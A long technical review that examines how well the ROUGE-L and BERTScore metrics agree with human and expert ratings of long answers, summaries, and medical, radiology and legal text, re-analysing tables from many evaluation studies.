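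That small drop makes BERTScore look worse than it is, because raw BERTScores fall in a narrow range. If the researchers used the package's default English encoder, whose baseline is about 0.831, the F-scores in the table rescale to 0.20, 0.21, 0.22, 0.11 and −0.03. On that scale, a bare title scores no higher than an unrelated sentence, as it should. The order of the first three rows is a more serious fault, and rescaling cannot change it. BERTScore ranked the half-length brief first, even though it gives no policy advice.

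Part of the explanation is that precision rose as sections were deleted, which is reasonable if those sections matched the published brief less closely than the rest. Recall should fall when content is missing, and it fell by 0.076 in total. But it fell by only 0.005 over the first two deletions, because words in the remaining sections closely matched the reference's implications and methods. It even rose slightly after the first deletion. Deleting tokens cannot improve the best match for any reference token unless the vectors change, so the encoder must have given the remaining words different vectors once their context changed.

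Wu and colleagues attribute the high scores to overlapping words. They did not test whether matches become easier as texts get longer, and they give these figures for a single brief.

One test of ROUGE scored a reworded version of a published brief's policy implications, with the meaning unchanged, against the original. For example, a sentence that began "A central bank climate index could increase transparency" was changed to begin with "Transparency" and mention the index later.

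| Score | F |
|---|---|
| ROUGE-1 (single words) | 0.4058 |
| ROUGE-2 (pairs of adjacent words) | 0.1606 |
| ROUGE-L | 0.2319 |

A ROUGE-L of 0.23 for two texts with the same meaning would put a faithful paraphrase barely above the estimated level for long unrelated texts. But the published scores do not match the two versions printed in the paper. Each version has about 130 words, and at least 81 of them appear in both in the same order, which gives a ROUGE-L of about 0.62. ROUGE-1 counts matching words in any order, so it must be at least as high. The published scores may come from a different pair of texts or from a calculation error.

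With the corrected figure, rewording still lowers the score by more than a third of the full score, so the paper's general point holds. The loss comes mainly from reordering within sentences. When the index and the transparency it brings swap places, the LCS can match only one of the two phrases. But the loss is much smaller than the table suggests, and a paraphrase that keeps the technical terms and the sentence order still scores far above an unrelated text.

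### Generic scores and purpose-built scorers

The largest comparison on longer documents comes from *LLMs Corrupt Your Documents When You Delegate* (Laban, Schnabel and Neville, 2026). The paper introduces DELEGATE-52, a benchmark that tests whether language models damage documents while editing them. The benchmark covers 52 professional domains, including accounting, crystallography, recipes, subtitles and music notation, and most of its documents have between 2,000 and 5,000 tokens.

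Each test pairs an editing instruction with one that reverses it. For example, a model might split a ledger into one file per expense category and then merge the files. If it makes no mistakes, the result has the same content as the original, so the original can serve as the reference and the result as the candidate.

To compare the two, Laban and colleagues wrote a separate scoring program for each domain. Each program parses the documents into components, compares them and combines the results. A recipe is split into ingredients with quantities and units, steps, and tips. Ingredients and steps each count for 40% of the score, and tips for 20%. Changing 200 g of butter to 800 g lowers the score sharply, but writing 0.2 kg or reordering the ingredients doesn't change it.

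The researchers then checked whether generic methods could replace these programs. They took 9,851 pairs of original and reconstructed documents, with up to ten pairs per domain in each of 20 score ranges, so that badly damaged and nearly perfect documents were both well represented. Many of the damaged documents were much shorter than the originals, which any method can detect, so the researchers also looked at a harder subset of about 4,600 pairs in which the reconstruction's length was within 20% of the original's. The table shows the Spearman correlation of four methods with the purpose-built scores.

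| Method | All pairs | Pairs of similar length |
|---|---|---|
| GPT 5.4 as a model judge | 0.634 | 0.474 |
| ROUGE-L | 0.624 | 0.433 |
| One embedding vector per document (nomic-embed-text) | 0.602 | 0.405 |
| BERTScore with RoBERTa-large | 0.413 | 0.284 |

On all pairs, ROUGE-L did almost as well as GPT 5.4, an OpenAI model from March 2026. Much of the agreement with the purpose-built scores came from length. Once the candidates were about as long as the references, every method in the table lost between 0.13 and 0.20. ROUGE-L, the embedding and a character-based edit distance all scored about 0.40, with ROUGE-L slightly above that. GPT 5.4 was the best judge of the harder pairs, but it cost about $4 per 1,000 judgements and accounted for less than a quarter of the variation in the purpose-built scores.

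BERTScore came last, and Laban and colleagues think its 512-token limit is the likely reason. With documents of 2,000 to 5,000 tokens, the encoder processes only 10% to 26% of the text. The benchmark's models typically made a few severe errors instead of many small ones, so an error confined to one passage would usually fall outside the part that BERTScore processes. The embedding model, which processes at least 8,000 tokens, did better. That is consistent with this explanation but doesn't prove it, because the embedding model also uses a different method, reducing each document to a single vector instead of matching tokens. Running BERTScore in windows over the same pairs would have separated the effect of the token limit from the effect of the method.

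The methods also erred in opposite directions. ROUGE-L and the edit distance tended to give low scores to documents that the purpose-built programs rated highly. For example, a correct ledger with its entries in a different order can score low because the LCS cannot match entries that have moved. Embeddings and model judges tended to give high scores to documents that resembled the original but contained consequential errors. ROUGE-L can also score a document too high, because one wrong quantity in 3,000 tokens barely lowers the score.

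A team that rejects every document with a ROUGE-L below some threshold will therefore throw out correct ones that a model has rearranged. Accepting every document that a model judge rates highly will instead let through some with wrong numbers.

This task favors scores that compare a candidate with a reference, because the ideal candidate has the same content as the reference, whereas an open-ended report can be good in many ways. The sample also spread the pairs evenly over good and bad results, which usually produces higher correlations than documents of similar quality do. Even so, ROUGE-L reached a correlation of only 0.433 on pairs of similar length.

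The main weakness of the comparison is that its ground truth comes from programs rather than expert judgements. If a program's parser ignores some aspect of a document, the program misses errors there, and a model judge that notices them will appear wrong. The researchers tested the programs by removing parts of a document and checking that the score fell in proportion, and they revised the parsers over several rounds of checks. They acknowledge that some bias probably remains. They also cite the comparison with generic methods as support for their programs, but that argument is circular because the comparison treats the programs' scores as correct. A low correlation could come from errors on either side.

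The programs also measure only part of a document's quality. According to Microsoft's *Further Notes on Our Recent Research on AI Delegation and Long-Horizon Reliability*, they check for meaningful changes in content, not formatting or style, and do not measure whether the model completed the task or a user would be satisfied. This suits ledgers and crystallography files, whose content can be listed item by item. The content of fiction can't be listed this way, so Laban and colleagues had to use a different method designed for creative writing.

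## Do the scores agree with human readers on long answers and summaries?

On long answers, ROUGE-L and BERTScore pick the answer that people prefer only slightly more often than chance. They agree with people much better when a question has a definite answer, or when people judge only how much of the reference's content a text contains. Published correlations are easy to misread because the same ratings can give a correlation near zero or a clearly negative one, depending on how researchers group the answers.

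### Experts choosing between two answers

Xu and colleagues hired experts for the first study aimed specifically at how to evaluate long answers. There were one to three experts each for biology, physics, chemistry, economics, law, technology and history. The questions were posted on two Reddit forums after GPT-3's training data ended. In each pair, the experts compared a popular human answer with either an answer by GPT-3 or a less popular human answer.

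The researchers then checked how often an automatic metric gave the higher score to the answer that the expert preferred, using other Reddit answers to the same question as references. They excluded history questions because most had no spare answer to use as a reference, leaving 109 pairs for ROUGE and BERTScore. They repeated the test on crowdworkers' choices from two 2021 projects, OpenAI's WebGPT and a study by Krishna, Roy and Iyyer.

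| Who chose, and between what | Pairs | ROUGE | BERTScore | Always the longer answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Experts, all pairs | 129 (109 for the two scores) | 58% | 57% | 68% |
| WebGPT, human or model answer | 637 | 53% | 57% | 52% |
| WebGPT, two model answers | 1,923 | 53% | 51% | 57% |
| Krishna, human or model answer | 419 | 43% | 46% | 61% |
| Krishna, two model answers | 370 | 52% | 61% | 48% |

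Both scores fall far short of the 80% agreement between two experts. With 109 pairs, the 95% confidence interval for ROUGE's 58% runs from about 49% to 67%, which includes the 50% expected from guessing. Choosing the longer answer did better than either score.

ROUGE's 43% in the fourth row is clearly worse than guessing. Crowdworkers in that study preferred the human answer 81% of the time, but the model's answer usually had the higher ROUGE score. The two scores also put the same answer first in only 63% of pairs.

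None of the 12 metrics that Xu and colleagues tested reliably predicted overall preference. The crowdworkers had also judged coherence and factual accuracy separately, and some metrics did better on one of these aspects. BERTScore matched their coherence judgments in 69% of the pairs of model answers from the Krishna study, but in only 39% of the pairs that included a human answer. QAFactEval, which compares an answer with evidence documents instead of a reference answer, had the best result for factual accuracy in the WebGPT data, at 69%.

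The experts' written reasons help explain the weak results. Ease of understanding was the most common decisive factor for both experts and crowdworkers, and similarity to a reference measures it only indirectly. Completeness was decisive in 12 of the 50 expert explanations and 6 of the 50 by crowdworkers, but the scores can measure it only as far as the reference is complete. Experts also rejected answers over single false claims, which hardly change either score. For example, one answer said that blood thinners break up blood clots, which the expert marked as wrong.

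### Larger collections of preferences

*LFQA-HP-1M* (Jahan, Iqbal and Ray Choudhury, 2026), a much larger collection, suggests that readers value similar things. It combines 1.3 million human preferences between long answers to about 300,000 questions. Most come from votes on Reddit and Stack Exchange, where a reply counts as preferred if it appeared later than another and still collected more votes. These votes are weaker evidence than an expert's choice because they also reflect jokes, timing and who happened to read the thread.

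The researchers rated a sample of about 5,000 pairs on nine qualities, mostly with software and language models, and fitted a simple statistical model that predicts the preferred answer from the differences in ratings. Coherence had the largest positive weight, 0.59, followed by completeness at 0.41 and conciseness at 0.17. Factual accuracy had a weight of only 0.05, although Xu's experts mentioned it more than anything else. The weights are only a rough ranking because they partly depend on how widely each rating varies. Still, the low weight for accuracy fits the earlier finding that people without specialist knowledge pay less attention to it.

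This simple model predicted 68% of the preferences, and the best model judge, GPT-4o, predicted 69%. Jahan and colleagues did not test ROUGE or BERTScore, but their result is relevant to both because neither directly measures coherence.

The references in Xu's experiment were ordinary Reddit answers, which may have weakened it. *LFQA-E* (ICLR 2026) was designed to avoid this problem. It has 1,618 questions and 7,323 comparisons in English and Chinese, on 15 subjects from history to engineering. The English references are top-ranked Reddit answers, and the Chinese ones come from exam papers. Two annotators checked every reference, and the researchers discarded any that either annotator found lacked the information needed to answer the question.

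The comparisons are deliberately hard. The human answers in a pair had similar votes or exam marks, and the model answers came from two models of similar strength. Annotators could also declare a tie. The table shows how often each method agreed with the annotators.

| Method | English | Chinese |
|---|---|---|
| Other human judges | 83% | 77% |
| Always the longer answer | 43% | 53% |
| ROUGE-1 | 56% | 50% |
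| BERTScore | 54% | 52% |
| GPT-4o as a judge | 62% | 53% |
| o1-mini as a judge | 63% | 59% |

The researchers used ROUGE-1 and did not report ROUGE-L. They rounded each score to three decimals, so two answers seldom tied, and almost every pair the annotators called a tie counts as an error. A coin toss between the two answers would be right less than half the time, so both scores did better than chance in English.

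The gain is small even though the annotators also judged each answer by how much of the reference's key information it contained. According to *LFQA-E*, the failures occur because two long answers on the same subject share many words, and the few statements that separate them have little effect on the score.

Model judges were also far from human performance. Six of them matched the experts on 66% to 74% of Xu's pairs, compared with 68% for always choosing the longer answer.

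### Questions with one answer and questions with many

A study published in 2025 found conditions in which the two scores do well. Xian, Fan and colleagues (2025), in *An Empirical Study of Evaluating Long-form Question Answering*, collected 5,236 answers by seven language models, including GPT-3.5, Mistral-7B and three versions of Llama. People rated 2,079 of them for correctness and informativeness, with a reference answer beside each one. The questions came from three datasets:

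- ASQA has ambiguous factual questions. Each has several interpretations, and each interpretation has its own short answer. People rated 343 answers to 50 of these questions.
- ANTIQUE has open questions that people asked on Yahoo! Answers. Many ask for reasons, instructions or experiences. People rated 1,386 answers to 200 questions.
- WikiEval has factual questions based on 50 Wikipedia pages. People rated 350 answers to 50 questions.

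For each dataset, the paper gives the Spearman correlation between every metric and the human ratings for each of the seven models, and again in a row labeled "Average". The values in that row differ from the mean of the seven model rows, so the table below shows both.

| Metric | Figure | ASQA | ANTIQUE | WikiEval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ROUGE-L | "Average" row | 0.11 | −0.08 | 0.56 |
| ROUGE-L | Mean of the seven models | 0.18 | 0.06 | 0.57 |
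| BERTScore | "Average" row | 0.16 | −0.24 | 0.56 |
| BERTScore | Mean of the seven models | 0.20 | 0.02 | 0.56 |
| GPT-4 judge with detailed instructions | "Average" row | 0.55 | 0.85 | 0.49 |
| GPT-4 judge with detailed instructions | Mean of the seven models | 0.55 | 0.71 | 0.46 |

On WikiEval, ROUGE-L and BERTScore both correlated slightly better with the human ratings than the GPT-4 judge did. This lead depends on the measure, since all three had a Kendall correlation of 0.43. With only 50 questions, a difference this small could easily disappear in another sample.

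Xian and colleagues attribute the contrast between the datasets to the type of question. WikiEval's questions are closed, meaning a good answer has to contain particular facts. If the reference contains those facts too, a good answer will share names, dates and terms with it. ANTIQUE's questions are open. Someone who asks how to get over a fear of flying could get equally good advice about breathing exercises or therapy, and the reference may mention only one.

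The explanation is plausible, but three datasets are too few to confirm it, because they also differ in subject, source and quality of references. The evidence within ANTIQUE is consistent with it. A breakdown of its questions into six types, such as requests for reasons, instructions and personal experience, showed negative correlations for ROUGE-L and BERTScore and much higher ones for the model judges.

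### Why pooling answers can change the sign

The "Average" row gives BERTScore a correlation of −0.24 on ANTIQUE, but the seven figures above it range from −0.10 to 0.26, so −0.24 can't be their average, weighted or not. The GPT-4 judge's figure in that row, 0.85, is also higher than its best result for any single model, 0.84. Xian and colleagues write that they computed correlations across the entire dataset, so the row almost certainly shows one correlation over the pooled answers of all seven models.

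An invented example shows how pooling can reverse a correlation. Two models each answer three questions. Each cell gives the human readers' mark out of 10, then the automatic score out of 100.

| Model | Question 1 | Question 2 | Question 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| P | 3 / 40 | 4 / 42 | 5 / 44 |
| Q | 7 / 30 | 8 / 32 | 9 / 34 |

Within each model, the answers people rate higher also get higher scores, so both Spearman correlations and their mean are 1. But people rate all of Q's answers above all of P's, while all of P's answers score higher than all of Q's. Pooling the six answers gives a Spearman correlation of −0.54.

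Something similar probably happened on ANTIQUE. The mean of the seven correlations for BERTScore is close to zero, so the score is almost no help in predicting which of a model's answers people rated highly. The pooled figure is negative because the models with better ratings tended to have lower BERTScores. Choosing among these models by BERTScore would probably have favored the worse ones.

Pooling instead raised the GPT-4 judge's correlation from 0.71 to 0.85, because the judge and the human raters largely agreed on which models were better. The judge's correlation is much higher than BERTScore's under both methods, by 1.09 in the pooled figures and 0.69 in the means.

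Xu and colleagues measured how often the better of two answers to the same question gets the higher score. Neither figure measures this. The correlation for a single model compares its answers to different questions, and some questions produce higher scores regardless of answer quality. The 0.56 on WikiEval may partly reflect these differences between questions.

The correlations for single models are also imprecise. People rated about 50 answers per model on ASQA and WikiEval, so a correlation below about 0.28 is not statistically distinguishable from zero at the 95% level. On ASQA, ROUGE-L's correlation was above this threshold for two of the seven models, and BERTScore's was for three.

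### The effect of answer length

Length is a likely reason the better models had lower scores. Xian and colleagues sorted the answers in each dataset by length and divided them into five equal groups. ROUGE-L and BERTScore fell as the answers got longer. On ANTIQUE, human ratings tended to rise with length, though less than the model judges' ratings did. A model that wrote longer answers could therefore get higher ratings from readers but lower ROUGE-L and BERTScore values.

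The fall occurs because sentences with no counterpart in the reference lower the precision of both scores, whether those sentences are padding or useful detail.

Krishnappa, Das and colleagues (2026), in *RECOM*, tried to measure how much of an apparent difference between models comes from length alone. They took 11,528 questions from AskReddit, a forum for opinions and personal stories, and asked five open language models to answer each in under 50 words. They used all the direct replies people posted to each question, typically 14, as references, and scored each answer by its highest ROUGE-L against any one reply.

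| Model | Average length in words | ROUGE-L (of 100) |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 11.9 | 21.1 |
| Falcon3-10B | 15.1 | 21.8 |
| Mistral-7B | 27.3 | 18.1 |
| Granite3.1-8B | 32.4 | 16.7 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 32.8 | 17.4 |

ROUGE-L was highest for the two models with the shortest answers and lowest for the two with the longest. The human replies averaged 19 words. Three model judges rated the same models' answers to 1,000 of the questions and found only small differences between those models.

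BERTScore precision seemed to separate the models better than other metrics did. The largest gap between two models was 0.63 standard deviations, usually considered a medium-sized effect, but it fell to 0.09 after the researchers removed the part that answer length could predict. A team that saw only the raw scores might have concluded that one model gave better answers, when it mainly gave shorter ones.

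The study used no human raters and no long answers, so it shows how the scores behave but not what readers want. Its BERTScores also come from layer 12 of RoBERTa-large instead of the usual layer 17, which may have affected them. But the same mechanism applies to longer texts, whose lengths can differ by much more than 20 words.

Adding a bonus for length would not solve the problem, because readers sometimes prefer shorter text. When WebGPT's crowdworkers judged the coherence of human and model answers, they preferred the shorter one 62% of the time. Conciseness also had a positive weight in the analysis by Jahan and colleagues.

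### Long summaries

A summary has to cover its source document, so its content can vary less than an answer to an open question can. In the studies below, the source documents are long but the summaries are usually a few hundred words, so BERTScore's input limit matters less than it does for full reports.

Koh, Ju and colleagues (2022), in *How Far are We from Robust Long Abstractive Summarization?*, studied summaries of scientific papers and US government reports, with source documents averaging more than 6,000 tokens. Three annotators read 204 machine summaries from each collection, 4,190 sentences in total. They rated *relevance*, the share of the reference summary's main ideas that the candidate contained, and *factual consistency*, the share of its sentences without errors about the source. ROUGE predicted relevance better than the other metrics tested.

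That result does not extend to accuracy. Some of the summarizers received only source sentences selected to have as much ROUGE overlap as possible with the reference summary. This raised their scores. One model's ROUGE-L on government reports, for example, rose from 55.2 to 60.5 out of 100. Annotators found these summaries more relevant but often less factually consistent. Koh and colleagues suspect that the selected sentences did not fit together and that the models therefore connected them wrongly.

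*LongDocFACTScore* (2023) compared metrics with human ratings of factual consistency in summaries of long scientific papers. ROUGE-2 and BERTScore did best among the existing metrics, ahead of some designed to detect factual errors, but none of them correlated strongly with the ratings.

*EVA-Score* (2024) introduces a new metric and tests older ones. The metric splits the reference and the candidate into single facts, and a language model checks whether each fact in one text also appears in the other. The researchers tested it on summaries of news, scientific papers, government reports and books. People scored 50 summaries by doing the same fact-by-fact comparison by hand. These human scores measure shared content, so the test favors EVA-Score, which follows the same steps.

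| Metric | Document-level Pearson | Document-level Spearman | "System-level" Spearman | "System-level" Kendall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ROUGE-1 | 0.31 | 0.16 | 0.80 | 0.67 |
| ROUGE-2 | 0.41 | 0.20 | 0.40 | 0.33 |
| BERTScore | 0.53 | 0.53 | 0.60 | 0.33 |
| GPT-4o judge, reasoning step by step | 0.34 | 0.46 | 0.95 | 0.91 |
| EVA-Score | 0.71 | 0.67 | 1.00 | 1.00 |

At the document level, BERTScore did better than the GPT-4o judge and both versions of ROUGE. With 50 summaries, the 95% confidence interval for BERTScore's Pearson correlation is roughly 0.30 to 0.71. The paper does not test ROUGE-L.

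The document-level figures pool summaries from all the collections, so they may partly reflect differences between news and books. ROUGE-1, BERTScore and EVA-Score were lower on books than on news for all eight models the paper evaluates. Such a difference can raise a metric's correlation even if the metric can't distinguish a good book summary from a poor one.

The last two columns are much weaker evidence than they appear. The paper defines a system-level correlation as the average of the correlations for each dataset, but every pair of values in these columns could come from a single ranking of four items, with or without a tie. Averages over several datasets would be very unlikely to fit that pattern every time, so the figures probably rest on only four data points. Of the 24 possible orderings of four items, four give a Spearman correlation of 0.8 or more, so a random metric would do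 as well as ROUGE-1 one time in six. It would match EVA-Score's 1.00 one time in 24.

A summary can also get a high ROUGE score from common words alone, even when no reader would rate it highly. Yang and Wan (2022), in *Investigating Metric Diversity for Evaluating Long Document Summarisation*, scored scientific-paper summaries of up to 600 words, including one that only listed the stopwords in the reference. Its ROUGE-1 was 0.50, while five real summarization systems scored between 0.34 and 0.42.

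ROUGE-L has the same weakness. A list of the reference's stopwords in their original order is a subsequence of the reference, so its precision is 1. Its recall is the share of the reference's words that are stopwords, and a share of one third gives an F-score of 0.5. The published table has no ROUGE-L score for the list, but the highest it gives for any summary built from the reference is 0.486. That score probably belongs to the stopwords, because the other summaries of this kind reached at most 0.343. The real systems scored between 0.16 and 0.18.

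BERTScore did rank the stopword list last, at 0.74, but the worst real system scored only 0.80, and sentences picked at random from the paper scored 0.81. The test used no human ratings, and no system would produce such a list on its own. The test shows how much of a ROUGE score can come from words that carry no content.

### When agreement is good

A reference is more useful when it fixes the content of a good answer, as on WikiEval, and when more of its text is that content. ASQA's questions have definite answers, but ROUGE-L's correlation with human ratings there was only 0.11. Xian and colleagues also tested *exact match*, which checks only how many of the required short answers appear in the text. On the same answers, its correlation was 0.41, close to the 0.42 of a GPT-4o judge with simple instructions. The references specified the right facts, but ROUGE-L gave the words around them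 equal weight. If the required facts can be listed, checking for them is likely to work better than comparing whole texts.

Agreement also depends on what readers judge. In a second test of EVA-Score, people chose the better of two summaries by fluency, consistency and informativeness together. BERTScore matched only 50% of these choices, although it had a correlation of 0.53 with the marks for shared facts. ROUGE-1 matched 57% of the choices.

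Finally, the candidates have to differ enough in quality for the scores to agree with human readers. Deutsch and colleagues found almost no correlation between ROUGE and human judgment for summarization systems with similar scores, and current systems often score that close together. LongEval-RAG, a contest in which programs answer questions from retrieved documents, uses ROUGE-L and BERTScore as its primary measures. *Candidate-Constrained Retrieval-Augmented Generation for LongEval-RAG* (2026) reports that seven versions of one team's program ranged only from 0.155 to 0.167 in ROUGE-L and from 0.150 to 0.168 in BERTScore.

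The organizers also measured *nugget coverage*, the share of key points that an answer contains. Coverage ranged from 0.28 to 0.37. The version with the highest BERTScore also had the highest coverage, but the version with the highest ROUGE-L came fourth in coverage and the one with the lowest ROUGE-L came second. A 0.01 lead in ROUGE-L therefore did not predict which version covered more key points.

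## Do the scores hold up on medical, legal and scientific documents?

ROUGE-L and BERTScore usually agree only weakly with experts on specialist documents. Most of the evidence comes from radiology, where their correlations with radiologists' error counts range from 0.67 down to almost zero. The higher correlations come mainly from comparing reports on different patients. In a test on French insurance clauses, BERTScore correlated moderately with law students' ratings but was usually higher than them. On scientific writing, the two metrics rank systems similarly to each other but differently from a model judge.

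### What is different about specialist text

Much of the wording in a specialist document is standard, but a single word can decide whether the text is right. For example, a radiologist's report on a chest X-ray might read: "The heart size is normal. There is no pleural effusion or pneumothorax. There is a small nodule in the left upper lobe." A pleural effusion is fluid around the lung, and a pneumothorax is air around it. The table shows the scores of three invented candidates against this report.

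| Candidate | Error | ROUGE-L |
|---|---|---|
| The same report with "right" instead of "left" | Nodule in the wrong lung | 0.95 |
| The first two sentences, then "The lungs are clear." | Nodule missed | 0.68 |
| "Small left upper lobe nodule. Heart size normal. No effusion or pneumothorax." | None | 0.41 |

A doctor would reverse this ranking. The report that misses the nodule gets 0.68 mainly because it repeats the reference's first two sentences, 12 words that would apply to most healthy patients. The correct report scores lowest because it is brief and mentions the nodule first.

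Errors also differ in how much they matter. For *RadMatch* (Corbière, Machado and colleagues, 2026), radiologists marked up 300 CT reports, with two radiologists reading each one. They recorded 1,582 errors but rated only 29% of them clinically significant. ROUGE-L and BERTScore cannot distinguish a harmless addition from a dangerous one.

*“Small” Large Language Models in the Hospital* gives an argument for word matching in medicine, which is that medical text has to keep exact terms because paraphrasing a critical concept can introduce an error that a vector-based measure may miss. The researchers therefore evaluated summaries with a version of ROUGE that includes a length penalty. Matching exact words makes sense for drug names and diagnoses, but ordinary ROUGE-L gives those terms no more weight than "the".

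The same researchers wanted medical professionals to rate the summaries but gave up because it would take too long and too few experts were available. Good references also take a long time to write. Ruan, Nair and colleagues (2025) report in *ExpertLongBench* that a proficient lawyer needs more than ten hours to summarize a complex case. Test collections in these fields are therefore often small, with only a few raters.

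### Radiology reports on different patients

Radiologists can count a candidate report's errors by comparing it with the original. Corbière and colleagues gathered four collections of such counts. The table shows each metric's Kendall correlation with them, with signs set so that higher values mean better agreement. RadMatch, the researchers' own metric, uses a language model to list the findings in both reports, pair them and grade the differences.

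| Collection | Candidates | Radiologists | ROUGE-L | BERTScore | RadMatch | Radiologists with each other |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ReXVal, chest X-rays | 200 | 6 | 0.56 | 0.49 | 0.79 | 0.81 |
| RadPref, chest X-rays | 200 | 3 | 0.39 | 0.37 | 0.63 | 0.77 |
| RadEvalExpert, chest X-rays | 624 | – | 0.04 | 0.03 | 0.52 | – |
| MetricEval-BodyCT, chest and abdomen CT | 300 | 2 per report | 0.06 | 0.04 | 0.45 | 0.40 |

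The ReXVal figures cover all errors, and the others cover only clinically significant ones. On RadEvalExpert and the CT reports, neither score's agreement with radiologists is distinguishable from zero. Disagreement among radiologists doesn't explain the CT result. When they counted all errors instead of only significant ones, their agreement with each other was 0.69, but their agreement with ROUGE-L was 0.07 and with BERTScore 0.05.

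The CT collection is a hard test for both scores. For each scan, Corbière and colleagues had Claude Opus 4.8 rewrite the reference three times in one new style and insert between zero and seven errors. Rewriting changes many words, but an error may change only one or two. The style also varies from scan to scan, and the correlations pool all 300 reports, so differences in style probably hide much of the effect of the errors.

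The two scores get their best results on ReXVal (2023). *CRIMSON* (2026) divided it into four sets of 50 reports and compared metrics with the number of significant errors. ROUGE-L's correlations were between 0.54 and 0.67, and BERTScore's between 0.46 and 0.58. But each set has only one candidate report per X-ray, so these correlations measure whether a score is lower for patients whose reports contain more errors, not whether it is higher for the better of two reports on the same patient.

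Patients with more abnormalities get longer radiology reports. *Can Jev Judge Radiology Reports?* (2026) notes that a report with more findings offers more opportunities for counted errors. It also has more wording that can differ from the reference, so ROUGE-L can fall as errors rise without detecting any of them. In *RadRef*, Schwartz, Ropp and colleagues (2026) found that report length alone had a Kendall correlation of 0.546 with the pooled error counts in ReXVal, almost the same as ROUGE-L's 0.56.

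### Radiology reports on the same patient

Schwartz and colleagues then compared only reports on the same X-ray. They counted how often each metric gave the higher score to the report with fewer false or missed findings, leaving out pairs that the metric scored equally.

| Metric | Agreement with radiologists |
|---|---|
| CRIMSON (a language model grades errors by clinical importance) | 76.9% |
| GREEN (a language model counts significant errors) | 73.9% |
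| BERTScore | 57.5% |
| ROUGE-L | 50.2% |

ROUGE-L ordered the ReXVal pairs no better than chance, and BERTScore did only slightly better. The way ReXVal was built may have put both metrics at a disadvantage. The candidates are real reports on other patients, each retrieved because it scored highly on one of four metrics, including BERTScore. BERTScore should therefore usually rank the report it was used to select near the top, whatever errors that report contains. But metrics based on language models ordered about three quarters of the same pairs correctly, so the reports can be told apart. *ReEvalMed* (2025) argues that a high correlation with ReXVal's error counts is not enough to show that a metric is clinically reliable.

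One result favoring BERTScore on model-written reports seems fragile. *RadEval* (2025) introduced RadEvalExpert, a collection in which three models each wrote a report for every reference. BERTScore did not track significant errors across the whole collection, but it was among the three best metrics when the researchers compared reports within the same study. When Corbière and colleagues repeated the within-study analysis, BERTScore and ROUGE-L each had a correlation of only 0.06, compared with 0.12 for BLEU and 0.21 for GREEN.

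Schwartz and colleagues also had two radiologists mark errors in 100 reports by two current models, MAIRA-2 and LLaVA-Rad. BERTScore ordered reports by false findings the same way as the second radiologist 67.7% of the time, and ROUGE-L did so 65.7% of the time. Both scores did better than chance and better than the first radiologist's counts, which matched the second radiologist's order 57.5% of the time. Against the first radiologist, BERTScore matched 59.0% of the time and ROUGE-L 44.6%, and neither differed reliably from chance. For missed findings, neither score was reliably better than chance against either radiologist.

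A further test compared MAIRA-2's report on each of 150 X-rays with one that contained no findings. BERTScore gave the empty report the higher score in 90.7% of cases, compared with 54.7% for CRIMSON, 10.7% for GREEN and 1.0% for BLEU. An empty report does at least contain no false findings, but anyone who used BERTScore to choose between these reports would usually choose the empty one.

If the radiologist who wrote the reference missed something, comparing the candidate with the reference cannot reveal that the candidate missed it too. Schwartz and colleagues propose a metric that avoids this by checking the report against findings that other models detect in the X-ray itself. It agreed with the radiologists on 73.1% of pairs without using a reference.

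### Patient summaries and medical answers

The two scores do somewhat better on other medical text, particularly at ranking whole systems. The most favorable result comes from *Key aspects of fine-tuning and applying LLM-as-a-judge for clinical data summaries*. Experts rated six models' summaries of patient data, and the researchers also scored the summaries automatically, comparing each with its source text because they had no reference summaries.

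| Model | Experts' average rating for relevance | Average BERTScore | Average ROUGE-1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.3-70B | 3.83 | 0.77 | 0.38 |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 3.80 | 0.77 | 0.35 |
| Gemma-2-27B | 3.57 | 0.76 | 0.37 |
| Gemma-3-12B | 3.27 | 0.75 | 0.34 |
| Qwen3-32B | 2.60 | 0.73 | 0.32 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 2.36 | 0.72 | 0.29 |

The researchers concluded that automatic metrics were "poorly applicable" to their task. Yet BERTScore ranked the models in the same order as the experts did for relevance, apart from one tie, and ROUGE-1 swapped only one pair of adjacent models. The study did not use ROUGE-L. The comparison covers only six system averages, and the best model's rating was almost 1.5 points above the worst, so the result is little evidence of whether either metric can choose between two summaries of the same patient's data.

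*Bridging the English-Arabic Medical Knowledge Gap* (2026) gives a similar result for short medical answers in Arabic. People marked answers by 18 models as correct or incorrect. Across the models, BERTScore had a Spearman correlation of 0.715 with the share marked correct. That is useful agreement, but a model judge reached 0.982, and short answers are easier to score than documents.

Agreement is lower for individual answers. *Automating evaluation of LLM-generated responses to patient questions about rare diseases* compared physicians' scores for model-written answers with automatic scores that used a reference answer.

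| Method | Spearman correlation with physicians |
|---|---|
| ROUGE-L | 0.325 |
| BERTScore | 0.406 |
| Open-weight model judges | 0.506 to 0.608 |
| GPT-4 as a judge | 0.758 |

The published significance levels imply a sample of about 150 answers, so the 95% confidence interval for BERTScore's correlation is roughly 0.26 to 0.53. Both scores therefore correlate somewhat with the physicians' opinions, but less than even the weakest model judge did.

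Two other projects reached similar conclusions about clinical text. A pilot study, *Evaluating Medical Text Summaries Using Automatic Evaluation Metrics and LLM-as-a-Judge Approach*, found that automatic metrics correlated weakly with expert scores, though BERTScore correlated better than the others. *MedHELM* (2025), a large set of medical tests for language models, includes writing clinical notes and answering patients. It collected clinicians' ratings for one task of each kind and kept ROUGE and BERTScore only as secondary metrics because of their "limited alignment with clinical judgment".

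BERTScore can work well when the output only needs to be similar to the reference. *Clinical BERTScore* (2023) tested it on medical speech recognition, where a transcript should reproduce what the speaker said. Clinicians judged which of two transcripts was better or whether they were equal, and BERTScore matched their majority choice 67.2% of the time, more often than the other existing metrics. Giving medical terms extra weight raised this to 75.9%. On items where more than four fifths of the clinicians agreed, BERTScore matched them 84.4% of the time and the weighted version 87.5%. Clinical notes and summaries have no single correct wording, so these results are weak evidence of how well BERTScore works on them.

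### Legal clauses

Beauchemin and colleagues tested insurance clauses at the sentence level. Each item paired a passage of one to five sentences from a French-language insurance form with a simplified version by GPT-4 Turbo. Five law students rated 297 of these pairs for how well the simplification preserved the legal meaning.

The students first decided whether a simplification was accurate (7 to 10 points), imprecise (2 to 6) or clearly wrong (1). Starting from the top of that range, they took off a point for each legal error, such as an invented fact, a missing exception or a contradiction of the original. They also took off a point if the simplification used two different words for the same legal term. Their marks therefore reflect the number of errors rather than similarity.

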